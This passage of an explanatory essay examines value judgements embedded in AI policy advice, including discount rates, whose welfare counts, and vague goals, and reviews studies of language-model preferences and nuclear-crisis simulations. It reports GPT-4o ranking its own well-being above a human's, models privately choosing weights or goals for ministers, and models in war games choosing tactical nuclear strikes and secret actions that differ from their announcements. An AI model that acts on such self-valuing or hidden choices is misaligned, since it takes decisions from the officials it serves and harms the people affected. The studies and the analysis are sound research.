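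Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for where in the model the preference arises. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes long lists of numbers to the next. The researchers copied some of these numbers from a run in which the model made one choice into a run in which it made the other, and checked whether the choice changed. This and three other methods pointed to the upper half of the layers. The preference became clear between the end of the question and the first word of the answer. In such cases, the model already favors one option before it gives any reasons.

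The researchers could also push the model in either direction by adding a fixed list of numbers at one layer. At the most effective setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. When the model wrote longer answers, they shifted from dealing with immediate emergencies to planning strategy. Pushing harder made the text worse. This is early evidence from one small model, and the intervention moves the model toward "longer term" in general but can't set a specific discount rate, such as 3 percent.

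### Asking a model to act on people's long-term interests

A minister is more likely to ask an adviser to "take the long view" than to adjust its internal numbers. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this request in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They used a distinction from political theory between a delegate, who votes as the people she represents would vote, and a trustee, who uses her own judgment about what is good for them. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would use his own judgment.

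The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 varied Americans, then asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic how each of them should vote on policy proposals. As delegates, the models predicted the person's vote. As trustees, they scored how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers then multiplied each score by a number *α* once for each period of delay and added up the results. If *α* is 1, the last five years count as much as the first five, and if it is 0.5, they count 1/32 as much. In a simpler version, the models gave one short-term and one long-term score.

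Giving more weight to the long term moved the votes toward the models' own opinions. On contested issues, GPT-4o's votes matched its own opinion for 63 percent of the invented people when it acted as a delegate, and for 83 percent when it acted as a trustee with a strong long-term focus. For the other three models, the match rate rose by 11 to 15 percentage points. Across models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. The models' own positions on contested issues were more often liberal than conservative. The votes of Republican and low-income people changed most.

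On five subjects where experts largely agree, such as the importance of vaccination, the trustees' votes moved toward the expert view. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 to almost 100 percent. Fulay and colleagues see this as a benefit of the trustee role. It may be, but the models' own opinions already matched the experts' on all five subjects, so a model that followed its own opinions more closely would have produced the same result.

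In this experiment the researchers chose the weight on the future, and the models estimated what the future would be like. No one knows how higher immigration would affect a particular retired mechanic's life in 25 to 30 years. A model that has to estimate this anyway may rely on its general view of immigration, and a higher *α* gives that estimate more influence. A minister who asks for the long view may therefore get advice that depends more on the model's politics. She could ask for year-by-year estimates and have an official apply the discount rate in a spreadsheet. The government would then set the rate, but the estimates would still include the model's opinions.

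## Whose welfare counts

So far, the adviser has counted a billion lost in a neighboring state the same as a billion lost at home. At the original discount rate of 3.5 percent, that choice alone determines whether the adviser recommends building the reserve.

| Whose losses count | Average loss prevented | In today's money | Advice at a cost of 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home and neighbors | 0.10 × (120 + 80) = 20 billion | 10.05 billion | Build |
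| Home only | 0.10 × 120 = 12 billion | 6.0 billion | Do not build |

If only losses at home count, the reserve fails unless the discount rate is below about 0.9 percent. It fails at every official rate in the previous section, and even at the 1.5 percent that Freeman and Groom recommend for social insurance, where it is worth 8.9 billion.

### Who counts and how much

People have standing in an analysis if their gains and losses count at all. A group's welfare weight is the number an analyst multiplies its gains and losses by before adding them to those of others. In the original calculation, the neighbors had standing and a weight of 1. The recommendation changes if their weight falls below 0.99, so a very slight preference for citizens is enough to reject the reserve.

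Giving neighbors a weight of zero produces the same total as giving them no standing, but a minister can see a zero or low weight in the table, next to the 80 billion, and object to it. If the neighbors have no standing, the briefing describes only a crisis that would cost 120 billion, and nobody needs to find out what would happen across the border. Any weight above zero also allows a large enough loss abroad to outweigh any cost at home, which cannot happen if the people who suffer the loss have no standing.

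Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae brought the term "standing" into cost-benefit analysis in 1986. They took it from the courts, where it means the right to bring a case.

### Foreigners, future people, adversaries and animals

The line between "us" and "foreigners" is not always clear, because some residents are not citizens and some citizens live abroad. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US government's guide to assessing regulations, tells agencies to focus on citizens and residents and to report any effects on other people separately. A language model asked what is "best for the country" must also draw this line, but its answer usually doesn't state where.

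The reserve protects against a crisis in 20 years, and many of its victims will be children not yet born. Pure time preference gives future people less weight, and an analysis that stops after 50 years ignores all later harm at any discount rate. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that a large policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so a century later most people alive will be different individuals from those who would otherwise have lived. Hardly any of them could complain that the policy had made them worse off, since without it they wouldn't exist. Parfit thought that such a policy could still be wrong, but an adviser that counted only harm to particular people would find almost no victims, even if the policy slowly led to catastrophe.

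Suppose half of the foreign loss in the reserve case would fall on a hostile state. If the adviser leaves that state out, the reserve is worth 8.0 billion. If it counts the hostile state's losses as gains, the reserve is worth 6.0 billion, the same as if nobody abroad counted. This negative weight can combine a forecast that a poorer rival is less dangerous, which may be false, with the view that its citizens' suffering is good in itself, which few officials would defend openly. The laws of war give enemy civilians standing by forbidding attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, but they don't specify how many civilian deaths a given advantage would justify.

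Official analyses usually count animals only through their value to people. If bird flu kills a million hens, the loss is measured by what the farmers could have sold them for. Philosophers such as Peter Singer argue that an animal's suffering matters for its own sake, and that ignoring it because of the animal's species is a prejudice. Evidence about animals' brains and behavior can show whether hens suffer, but not how much a hen's suffering should count compared with a person's.

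### Why money values favor the rich

Counting every dollar of benefit equally favors richer people, even though it sounds neutral, because analysts usually measure a benefit by what people would pay for it or by the value of the property it protects. Suppose a government can afford one of two flood walls. One would save 100 houses worth $500,000 each, and the other would save 900 houses worth $50,000 each. The first wall has the larger measured benefit, $50 million compared with $45 million, although it protects a ninth as many houses.

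Distributional weights correct for this by counting money for more when it goes to poorer people:

Weight = (reference income / group's income)^*η*

Here *η* measures aversion to inequality, as it does in the Ramsey rule. If people in the first town earn ten times as much as people in the second, and *η* is 1, a loss in the poorer town gets ten times the weight. The second wall is then worth 450 million, against 50 million for the first. The British Green Book has suggested an *η* of 1.3 for such weights, which would multiply the poorer town's losses by about 20. For two decades, the same manual used an *η* of 1 in its discount rate, so it gave more weight to inequality between living people than to inequality between generations.

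In the reserve case, the weights depend on how rich the neighbors are. If they earn half as much as people at home and *η* is 1, their losses count double and the reserve is worth 14.1 billion. If they earn twice as much, their losses count half and it is worth 8.0 billion.

The economist Arnold Harberger objected in the 1970s that such weights can justify great waste. With a weight of 10, a project that takes 100 from the richer town and delivers 11 to the poorer one passes the test, even though 89 is lost. Many economists would rather choose the projects that produce the most and help the poor through taxes and benefits. That is a good argument within a country whose government actually does this, but it is weaker across borders, where there is no common treasury to compensate the neighbors.

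Governments already depart from pure money values when lives are at stake. American agencies assign the same value to a death whether the victim was rich or poor. In the early 2000s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried valuing the lives of people over 70 at more than a third less than those of younger people, but dropped the idea after a public outcry. There was a similar dispute in 1995, when economists working on a report for the IPCC valued deaths in poor countries at a tenth or less of those in rich countries, because people there could afford to pay less for safety. Critics could see the disputed figures in both cases.

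### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in money, of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. American agencies have used it to decide whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. The harm falls all over the world, so the estimate depends heavily on whose welfare counts.

| Estimate for a ton emitted in 2020 | Whose harm counts | Discount rate | Dollars per ton |
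|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration | Everyone's | 3 percent | about 50 |
| First Trump administration | Americans' | 3 percent | about 7 |
| First Trump administration | Americans' | 7 percent | about 1 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | Everyone's | 3 percent | 51 |
| EPA, 2023 | Everyone's | 2 percent | 190 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of standing because they use the same discount rate and models. Leaving out the rest of the world cuts the estimate by a factor of about seven. A rule that costs $30 for each ton it prevents would pass with the global figure but fail with the domestic one. The increase to $190 is harder to attribute because the EPA changed the discount rate and the climate and damage models at the same time.

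None of these figures gives extra weight to poor people's losses, although climate change will hit many poor countries hardest. An American analysis can therefore include people in every country and still count a ruined harvest in Malawi for very little, because the harvest was worth little money. Germany's environment agency does give poor people's losses extra weight in its own estimates.

The United States has largely stopped using the estimate. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that produced it, and the White House later told agencies to leave out climate costs when writing rules, except where a law requires them. Critics said this guidance would make it easier to weaken regulations on polluting industries (The Daily Climate, *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*). The guidance goes further than the domestic estimate did, because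 it also leaves out the harm emissions do to Americans.

On 12 February 2026, the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the vehicle emission standards based on it. EPA (2026) put the savings at more than $1.3 trillion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act*, the impact analysis for the repeal left out the health effects of other air pollutants, which the analyses for the 2024 rules had included. The 2024 analyses showed a net benefit from those rules, and three of the four scenarios in the 2026 analysis showed a net benefit from repealing the standards. Other assumptions also changed, so the difference isn't all due to what the EPA counted. But a minister who saw only "net benefits" on each cover would not know that the 2024 and 2026 analyses had counted different harms.

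### Whether advice to a government should put its own people first

The simplest argument for national partiality is that a government works for its citizens. They pay for the reserve, obey the laws and can vote the cabinet out, while the neighbors can do none of this. A lawyer who gave the other side's interests equal weight would serve the client badly, and the same could be true of an AI adviser employed by a state.

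Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, defended a weaker kind of partiality. He thinks that everyone has duties to everyone, but that these duties are carried out better if each state looks after particular people, just as a beach is safer when one lifeguard is responsible for each stretch. On this view, citizenship assigns responsibility without making anybody's welfare matter more. Refugees and people whose state has collapsed have no state looking after them, so other states would have to help them.

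The main argument against partiality is that nobody chooses where to be born. If a person's race is no reason to count her suffering for less, it is hard to see why her nationality should be. Defenders can reply that citizens share institutions and burdens, so their relationship is more than an accident of birth. That reply supports doing more for fellow citizens, but it doesn't obviously support giving everyone else's welfare zero weight.

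How much a government should count foreigners' losses depends largely on whether it is harming them or declining to help them. A parent may feed her own children before a stranger's, but she may not take the stranger's food. A government that refused to build the reserve for its neighbors would leave them no worse off than before, whereas emitting carbon dioxide makes people in other countries worse off. Someone could therefore consistently count only losses at home when assessing the reserve and still want a global social cost of carbon.

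Self-interest can also favor counting foreigners' welfare. If ten equal countries each suffer a tenth of the harm from each ton of emissions, and each counts only its own share, they will treat $50 of harm as $5 and emit far too much. Each would do better under an agreement to count the whole $50. In the reserve case, if neighbors paid two-fifths of the cost, the government would pay 6 billion for protection worth just over 6 billion to its own citizens. The reserve would then pass the cost-benefit test without anyone giving foreigners any weight. However, the neighbors may refuse to pay if they expect the government to build it anyway.

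A language model complicates the comparison with a lawyer, because the same model can serve many governments. If it favors whichever state is asking, it may give different advice to different states in a crisis. If it counts everyone equally, a minister who expects advice in the national interest could spend 10 billion on a reserve that she wouldn't have wanted. A model that consistently favored its developer's country would serve foreign clients even worse. There is no good reason to let the model make this choice privately. It could report the 6.0 billion at home and the 4.0 billion abroad on separate lines, much as the American manual requires, and the cabinet could decide how much the foreign figure counts.

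### Inferring exchange rates from forced choices

Models usually deny valuing some nations' lives above others when asked directly. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead tried to infer how models weigh these lives from the choices they make. The researchers gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people in one country or in another, and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated most questions ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because models sometimes favor one letter.

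They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility *μ* and some random variation *σ*, and the chance of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) )

Φ turns the gap in utility into a probability. With no gap the result is 50 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the gap grows. To compare quantities, the researchers fitted a curve for each country, with *N* as the number of lives:

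*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that have the same utility, based on a model's choices, as a given number of lives in another. For GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, roughly 10 lives in the United States were worth 1 in Japan. Lives in China ranked above American lives, and lives in Pakistan above both. Among religious groups, about 10 Christian lives were worth 1 atheist life. GPT-4o's choices also put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, which suggests that an AI adviser might count the welfare of AI systems even if no one had decided that it should.

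These ratios caused alarm, but the choices behind them may have been less extreme than the ratios suggest. In an invented example where *a* is 0.2 for both countries and *b* is 0.46 higher for Japan, one Japanese life equals e^(0.46/0.2), or about 10 American lives. Yet with a combined variance of 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68 percent of the time. The curve turns this moderate tendency into a ten-to-one ratio because it treats an increase from 1 life to 10 as equal to an increase from 10 to 100, an assumption that is common for money but odd for lives.

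Forcing a model to choose also affects the results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given similar comparisons on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, valued lives in different countries equally. When the scale had four points and no midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 percent of questions about their preferences when the options included "equal" and "depends".

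Mazeika and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. When a model always picks "A" whatever order the options come in, they treat it as indifferent, which makes their utilities fit the choices better. Because their method can register indifference, the ranking of countries can't be just a preference for one letter. But the ranking may still only show how the model breaks ties, as it might with a person who says she loves both her children equally but always rescues the older one. For a government, this would matter most when the options are close, as in the reserve case, where the margin is 50 million.

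### How the weights change with the writing task

Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's utilities remained consistent when the questions were translated into six other languages, contained typing errors, used new labels for the options or came with long stretches of irrelevant software text. This supported the idea that each model has a stable system of values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the task the model is working on, which those checks had left out.

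Five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, faced more than 1.2 million choices. Some choices were posed on their own, and others were part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason briefly before answering. One experiment compared 15 countries on traits such as life expectancy and having "cooler people". The other compared 50 outcomes, including sums of money, deaths prevented in seven world regions, animals saved and nuclear war.

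The order of the 50 outcomes was broadly similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between them. But about 61 percent of outcomes changed rank between at least two tasks, and human lives and animals were among the least stable categories. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked stopping an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven regions where the death could occur. It did so for none of the regions when it had no task or was writing a news article or Reddit post.

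Trhlik and colleagues measured exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate between money and human life varied less, by a factor of 1.89. Some of this variation seems to come from the models' reasoning. When Qwen3, one of the models, answered without reasoning first, the median factor fell to 1.36, although the rate between money and life still varied by a factor of 1.79.

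The factor of 2.47 covers all pairs, including money against nuclear war, so it doesn't measure how unequally models treat nationalities. It also can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's ten-to-one ratio, because Trhlik and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o and compared regions rather than countries. They also compared the utilities of fixed outcomes, while the earlier study estimated how many lives it would take to make two outcomes equal. A ratio of utilities can also vary greatly when one of them is close to zero, though this should affect the median less than the extremes.

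Their results still undermine the claim that a model has one fixed set of exchange rates. On one Llama model, changing the task significantly changed the comparisons of countries in 37 percent of tests, while rewording the instructions did so in 10 percent. The earlier stability checks had therefore varied the wording, which matters less. High correlations across all outcomes were also weak evidence about how models value lives, because nearly any model will rank curing Alzheimer's above nuclear war. *Utility Engineering*'s finding that models rank very different outcomes fairly consistently still holds. The claim that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at ten American lives is best treated as the result of asking an old model one kind of question.

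### Whether stable weights would be better

For a government that uses a model repeatedly, unstable weights on different nations' welfare are probably worse than stable ones, because a stable weight can be found, published and corrected. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73 to 91 percent. If a weight changes with the task, correcting it would take a separate test for every kind of document the model writes.

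Suppose the adviser gives the neighbors full weight in a cabinet paper but half weight in a draft speech. The reserve is worth 10.05 billion in the paper and 8.0 billion in the speech, so the prime minister could announce the opposite of what the cabinet had read. An official who noticed the difference could also get the answer she wanted by choosing the format.

Across many small decisions, some of the errors from unstable weights will cancel out, while a stable bias will push every decision the same way. If nobody tests the model, a stable bias against one group could therefore do more harm in total. This cancelling helps little with a decision like the reserve, which a government makes once.

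Neither study shows which weights a model would use in such a decision. Choosing between two one-line outcomes is very different from writing a briefing with costs, instructions and a named client. Mazeika and colleagues tested some open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities affect behavior outside forced choices, but choosing a painting is very different from advising on a national budget. Trhlik and colleagues tested tasks closer to ordinary use, but none involved advising a government. Their results give a ministry reason to test the model on the kinds of documents the ministry uses, since weights measured in a school essay may not carry over.

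### How models price people's time

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to act for a user who was offered money to accept a one-hour delay to an appointment. The study varied the user's country across 193 states and the payment from $1 to $25. It treated the lowest offer that a model tended to accept as the model's price for an hour of that person's time.

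On average, the models accepted $12.20 for users in Europe, $8.80 in Asia and $7.50 in Africa. The amount was highest for Europe with every model and lowest for Africa with four of the five. GLM-5.2's amount for Europeans was nearly six times its amount for Africans, while Mistral Large 3's was about 12 percent higher.

Differences in average income account for more than 80 percent of the variation between countries in how two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, value people's time. Economists often value an hour by what a person could earn in it, so these models may be reproducing a standard method. After an adjustment for national output per person, Africa no longer stood out, but the models valued people's time lower than expected in most Asian and South American countries.

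Some of the prices are unreliable. With one wording, Mistral Large 3's asking price was $25 in every country. That was the maximum allowed, so the price might have been higher without the cap. The models were also acting as personal assistants, and an assistant that refuses $5 on behalf of a poor user may not be helping that user. He et al. take no position on which prices are fair.

The question also arises when a government decides whose waiting time to cut. If an AI adviser used local income to value the hours saved at visa offices abroad, it would tend to recommend shortening the queue in Zurich before an equally long one in Nairobi. British transport officials have long avoided this result at home by using a standard value for leisure time, so that a bypass for a rich suburb doesn't take priority just because its drivers earn more.

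## Which goals are pursued

After ministers agree on a risk attitude, a discount rate and a weight for their neighbors' losses, they still have to tell the adviser what the reserve is for. In the original calculation, the adviser tried to keep average financial losses low, although nobody had asked it to.

### Goals, measures, limits and options

The question "Should we build the reserve?" leaves four choices to whoever answers it.

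| Choice | What it settles | In the original calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the policy is for | Protecting people from the crisis |
| Measure | Which number stands for the goal | The average loss in money |
| Limits | What would exclude an option, however good it is otherwise | None |
| Options | What the adviser compares | Building the reserve now, or not building it |

Advisers that share a goal can give opposite advice if they measure it differently. Suppose the government could spend the same 10 billion on an early-warning system that would halve the chance of the crisis but would not help people if the crisis came anyway. An adviser that measures protection by the chance of a crisis will prefer the warning system, because the reserve leaves that chance at 10 percent. One that measures it by the average loss will prefer the reserve, because it reduces that loss by 20 billion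 and the warning system reduces it by only 10 billion. In the Vietnam War, American commanders measured progress partly by the number of enemy dead. That number could rise even if the South Vietnamese government they were fighting to preserve grew no stronger.

Limits can make the rest of the analysis irrelevant. If the cabinet requires the chance of an unmet shortage to stay below 5 percent, the adviser has to recommend the reserve at any discount rate, because the chance is 10 percent without it and zero with it. If the cabinet instead caps this year's spending at 8 billion, the adviser has to reject the reserve, even if the crisis is certain.

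Each limit implies a judgment about what protection is worth, even though both sound like prudent management. The shortage rule would require the reserve even at a cost of 300 billion, which is more than the crisis would cost. It also makes tiny differences in a forecast decisive, because it requires the reserve if the chance of the crisis is 5.1 percent but requires nothing if it is 4.9 percent.

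If a cabinet adopted both limits, neither option would pass. But the government could build the reserve in two stages, paying 5 billion this year and 5 billion next year. This would satisfy both limits and cost 9.83 billion in today's money, 170 million less than building everything now.

| Goal or limits | Options compared | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss, discounted at 3.5 percent | Build now, or do not | Build, narrowly |
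| Chance of an unmet shortage below 5 percent | Build now, or do not | Build, at any discount rate |
| No more than 8 billion this year | Build now, or do not | Do not build |
| Both limits | Build now, or do not | Neither option passes |
| Both limits | Build now, build in two stages, or do not | Build in two stages |

Whoever writes the list of options can change the advice without changing any of the forecasts. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, complained that officials would offer a president nuclear war, surrender and the existing policy as options.

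### What a vague goal leaves to the adviser

A minister is more likely to ask which option would best "protect national security" than to specify a measure and a set of limits. If she means keeping the country supplied in a crisis, the adviser should recommend the reserve. If she means military strength, the 10 billion might do more good if spent on air defenses. If she mainly wants to avoid a war with a rival state that could mistake the reserve for war preparations, it may be better not to build it.

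The political scientist Arnold Wolfers warned in 1952 that people who agree on the phrase "national security" may disagree about what it means. He also pointed out that a country can have more or less security, and that it gets more by giving up other things it values. The phrase "national security" doesn't specify how much to give up.

An adviser can't rank the two options without deciding which of these meanings to use, or how much weight to give each. It could ask the minister what she means, but if it answers without asking, it chooses a goal for her. Its answer will probably repeat her phrase, as in "building the reserve best protects national security", so the goal will look like her own.

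### Goals that some people refuse to trade

Combining several goals in one calculation requires a rate at which a gain in one makes up for a loss in another. Some people deny that such a rate always exists. Suppose a neighboring state offers to store the country's emergency supplies for 4 billion, on condition that it decides when to open the warehouse. Accepting would save 6 billion but give up some sovereignty. A minister might find neither arrangement better than the other. If she thought them exactly equal, a price cut of 100 million should make her prefer the offer. If it doesn't, she doesn't consider them equal, and no exchange rate describes her view. The philosopher Joseph Raz called such options incommensurable. Critics of this argument reply that she may have a rate but be unsure what it is.

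Economists usually answer that governments trade such goals against each other, whatever they believe about them. A government that refuses to spend 10 million on a safer road junction, knowing that it would save one life, has valued the money above the life. Even a government that cared only about lives would need to compare costs. If the crisis would kill 10,000 people, the reserve would save 1,000 lives on average, at 10 million each. A road safety program that saves a life for every 5 million spent would save 2,000 lives with the same budget.

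This reply is right that decisions trade goals against each other, but it doesn't show that they do so at a single rate. In 1995, Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared more than 500 ways of saving lives in the United States. Some paid for themselves, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. No consistent price for a life could explain that range. The range also suggests that refusing to compare programs leads to avoidable deaths. Tengs later estimated that spending the same money on the most effective programs could save about 60,000 more people a year.

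A minister who won't trade a goal off against others can give it strict priority or turn it into a limit. An adviser that gave strict priority to saving lives would empty the treasury to prevent a single death, which no government does. A limit such as "no foreign government may control the stockpile" is more practical. It rules out the neighbor's offer and leaves the adviser free to weigh everything else. If the adviser instead gives sovereignty a weight in its calculation, it will recommend giving up sovereignty for a large enough offer, and the minister may not learn how large until it recommends one she finds unthinkable.

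### Fashionable goals

When a question doesn't specify a goal, language models tend to choose options that sound modern. In the Harvard Business Review article *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) examined seven common dilemmas in business strategy. Models mostly recommended that companies offer something distinctive rather than compete with standard products, use technology to help workers rather than replace them, and plan for the long term rather than the short term.

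*Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on 15,000 simulations that researchers ran on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers expected the answers to vary if the models went by the details of each case, but the answers usually clustered on the same option. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often didn't change the pattern. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced the preferences only modestly, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*.

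Romasanta and colleagues think the models picked up the favorable or unfavorable associations of words such as "augmentation" and "commoditization" from their training text. Long-term planning may suit most companies, so similar answers don't prove that the advice was bad. It is more worrying that adding detail changed the answers little, because this suggests that an unusual company would get much the same advice as a typical one.

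ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing one. The University of Duisburg-Essen suggests treating such mixed advice as a warning sign and assessing each option's risks and benefits separately. A government that followed the mixed advice would still have to decide which goal to prioritize when it could not fund both.

In the reserve case, building sounds more far-sighted and resilient than not building. A model with the same habit in public policy might recommend the reserve even if it cost 12 billion. But the study tested only business questions, so it can't show whether models do this when advising governments.

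### Dividing a national budget

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, had models choose among public goals directly. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide social budgets of $390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany among 72 items in 12 areas. The prompt described each country's main problems. Each model answered six times per country, which gave 48 budgets.

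The researchers compared these budgets with approximate shares of actual European social spending, based on data from the EU's statistics office and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The table shows the models' pension and housing figures for Spain, and those for Germany were slightly lower. The last two columns show the shares recalculated as if the five areas were the whole budget.

| Area | Actual share, percent | Models' average, percent | Actual share of the five areas | Models' share of the five areas |
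|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45 | 15.3 | 49 | 26 |
| Health | 25–30 | 18.6 | 32 | 31 |
| Families and children | 8–10 | 5.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Employment | 5–6 | 11.2 | 6 | 19 |
| Housing | 1–3 | 8.7 | 2 | 15 |

The models gave pensions about a third of their actual share and housing more than four times its share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that models reflect public debate, in which housing shortages and youth unemployment get more attention than routine pension payments.

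Part of the gap arises because the two sets of figures cover different areas. The five areas and disability benefits account for nearly all of the actual spending in the reference figures, whereas the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, which left less for everything else. When we compare only the five areas, the shortfalls in health and family spending disappear. The models still give pensions only about half their actual share, and the excess for housing and employment grows.

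The list of items may also have influenced the models. Five of the 72 items concerned pensions and older people, and seven concerned housing. Splitting the money equally among the items would give 6.9 percent to pensions and 9.7 percent to housing. GPT-4o gave Spanish pensions 7.9 percent, and the four models gave housing an average of 8.7 percent. The models didn't just split the money equally, since GPT-4o gave justice far less than an equal share. But a list with 20 pension items and one housing item might well have produced very different priorities.

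Even with a perfect comparison, actual spending would be a poor standard for judging goals. It reflects promises made decades ago, and a country with a housing crisis may be spending too little on housing. The models may have allocated more to housing and youth unemployment because the prompt mentioned Spain's housing crisis and its youth unemployment rate of about 28 percent.

Actual spending is a better test of whether a budget is feasible. The models' average budget would cut Spanish pensions by about $100 billion a year, although people have already earned most of those pensions under existing law. A human expert would probably treat these commitments as a limit on cuts without being told. So the low pension share may result from leaving out this limit rather than from giving old people lower priority.

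The models can be compared with each other without an outside standard. Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6 percent of the budget, $69 billion a year more than GPT-4o did. This priority was consistent, with a share between about 24 and 26 percent in all six of Claude's budgets for Spain. DeepSeek's share for Spanish health care ranged from 7 to 24 percent. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each proposed almost the same budget for both countries, although the prompts described different problems. A finance ministry that used one of these models would get spending priorities along with the calculations, and some of those priorities could change each time it asked.

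### Whether to use force

A disagreement about goals can have worse consequences in a crisis between states. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, with different countries put into the same scenarios to produce 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a state considers an old border treaty unfair and wants the natural resources in the disputed area. It can accept the border or send in troops to force a negotiation. The answer depends on how much the land is worth compared with peace, which the question does not specify.

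When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and a small Llama model recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The results were similar when the researchers compared only the scenarios that applied to all five countries. Differences between models were statistically significant only for escalation, which GPT-4o recommended least often.

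The list of options also affected the recommendations. When Jensen and colleagues added a threat of force as a middle option, Gemini usually chose it. All the models recommended large interventions less often when they could choose a smaller one. If an official offers only "attack" and "do nothing", a model might therefore recommend an attack even if it would have recommended a threat given the choice.

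In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, each lasting many turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

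Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation randomly made its chosen action more extreme to represent an accident. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The most conciliatory action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of their choices. In Payne's earlier study of gains and losses, models had almost never escalated in English-language scenarios.

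Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate.

He suggests that training may have made conceding harder to learn than escalating, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that every game ended with a winner and a loser. If a leader faces certain defeat on the last turn and all defeats are equally bad, a nuclear strike with a 10 percent chance of winning is better than a concession, which has none. Even a very cautious leader would choose the strike, because only victory counts. If deaths also counted, the strike would look terrible. The games show that models will use nuclear weapons when playing to win, but not whether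 they would recommend a victory that caused so many deaths.

### Nuclear advice to real states

The states in Payne's study were fictional, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) had eight models advise real ones. Two specialists wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 were about escalation. There were 25 each on arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and whether a state should seek such weapons itself. Varying the states and adding sentences turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

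In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and each model recommended a nuclear strike in fewer than 2 percent of its answers.

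Models recommended a nuclear option much more often to some states than to others, on average in 31 percent of answers to North Korea, 20 percent to Pakistan and 10 percent to the United States. In another test, the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the share of answers recommending a nuclear option by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by just over 4 points each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

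A model's caution in a crisis didn't predict its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude never recommended nuclear use, yet it refused arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini refused them about 70 percent of the time.

### Goals, risk attitudes and instability

These results could arise even if GLM gives peace as much weight as ERNIE does. GLM may forecast a higher chance that threats will work, or it may accept more risk. Its answers may also be erratic.

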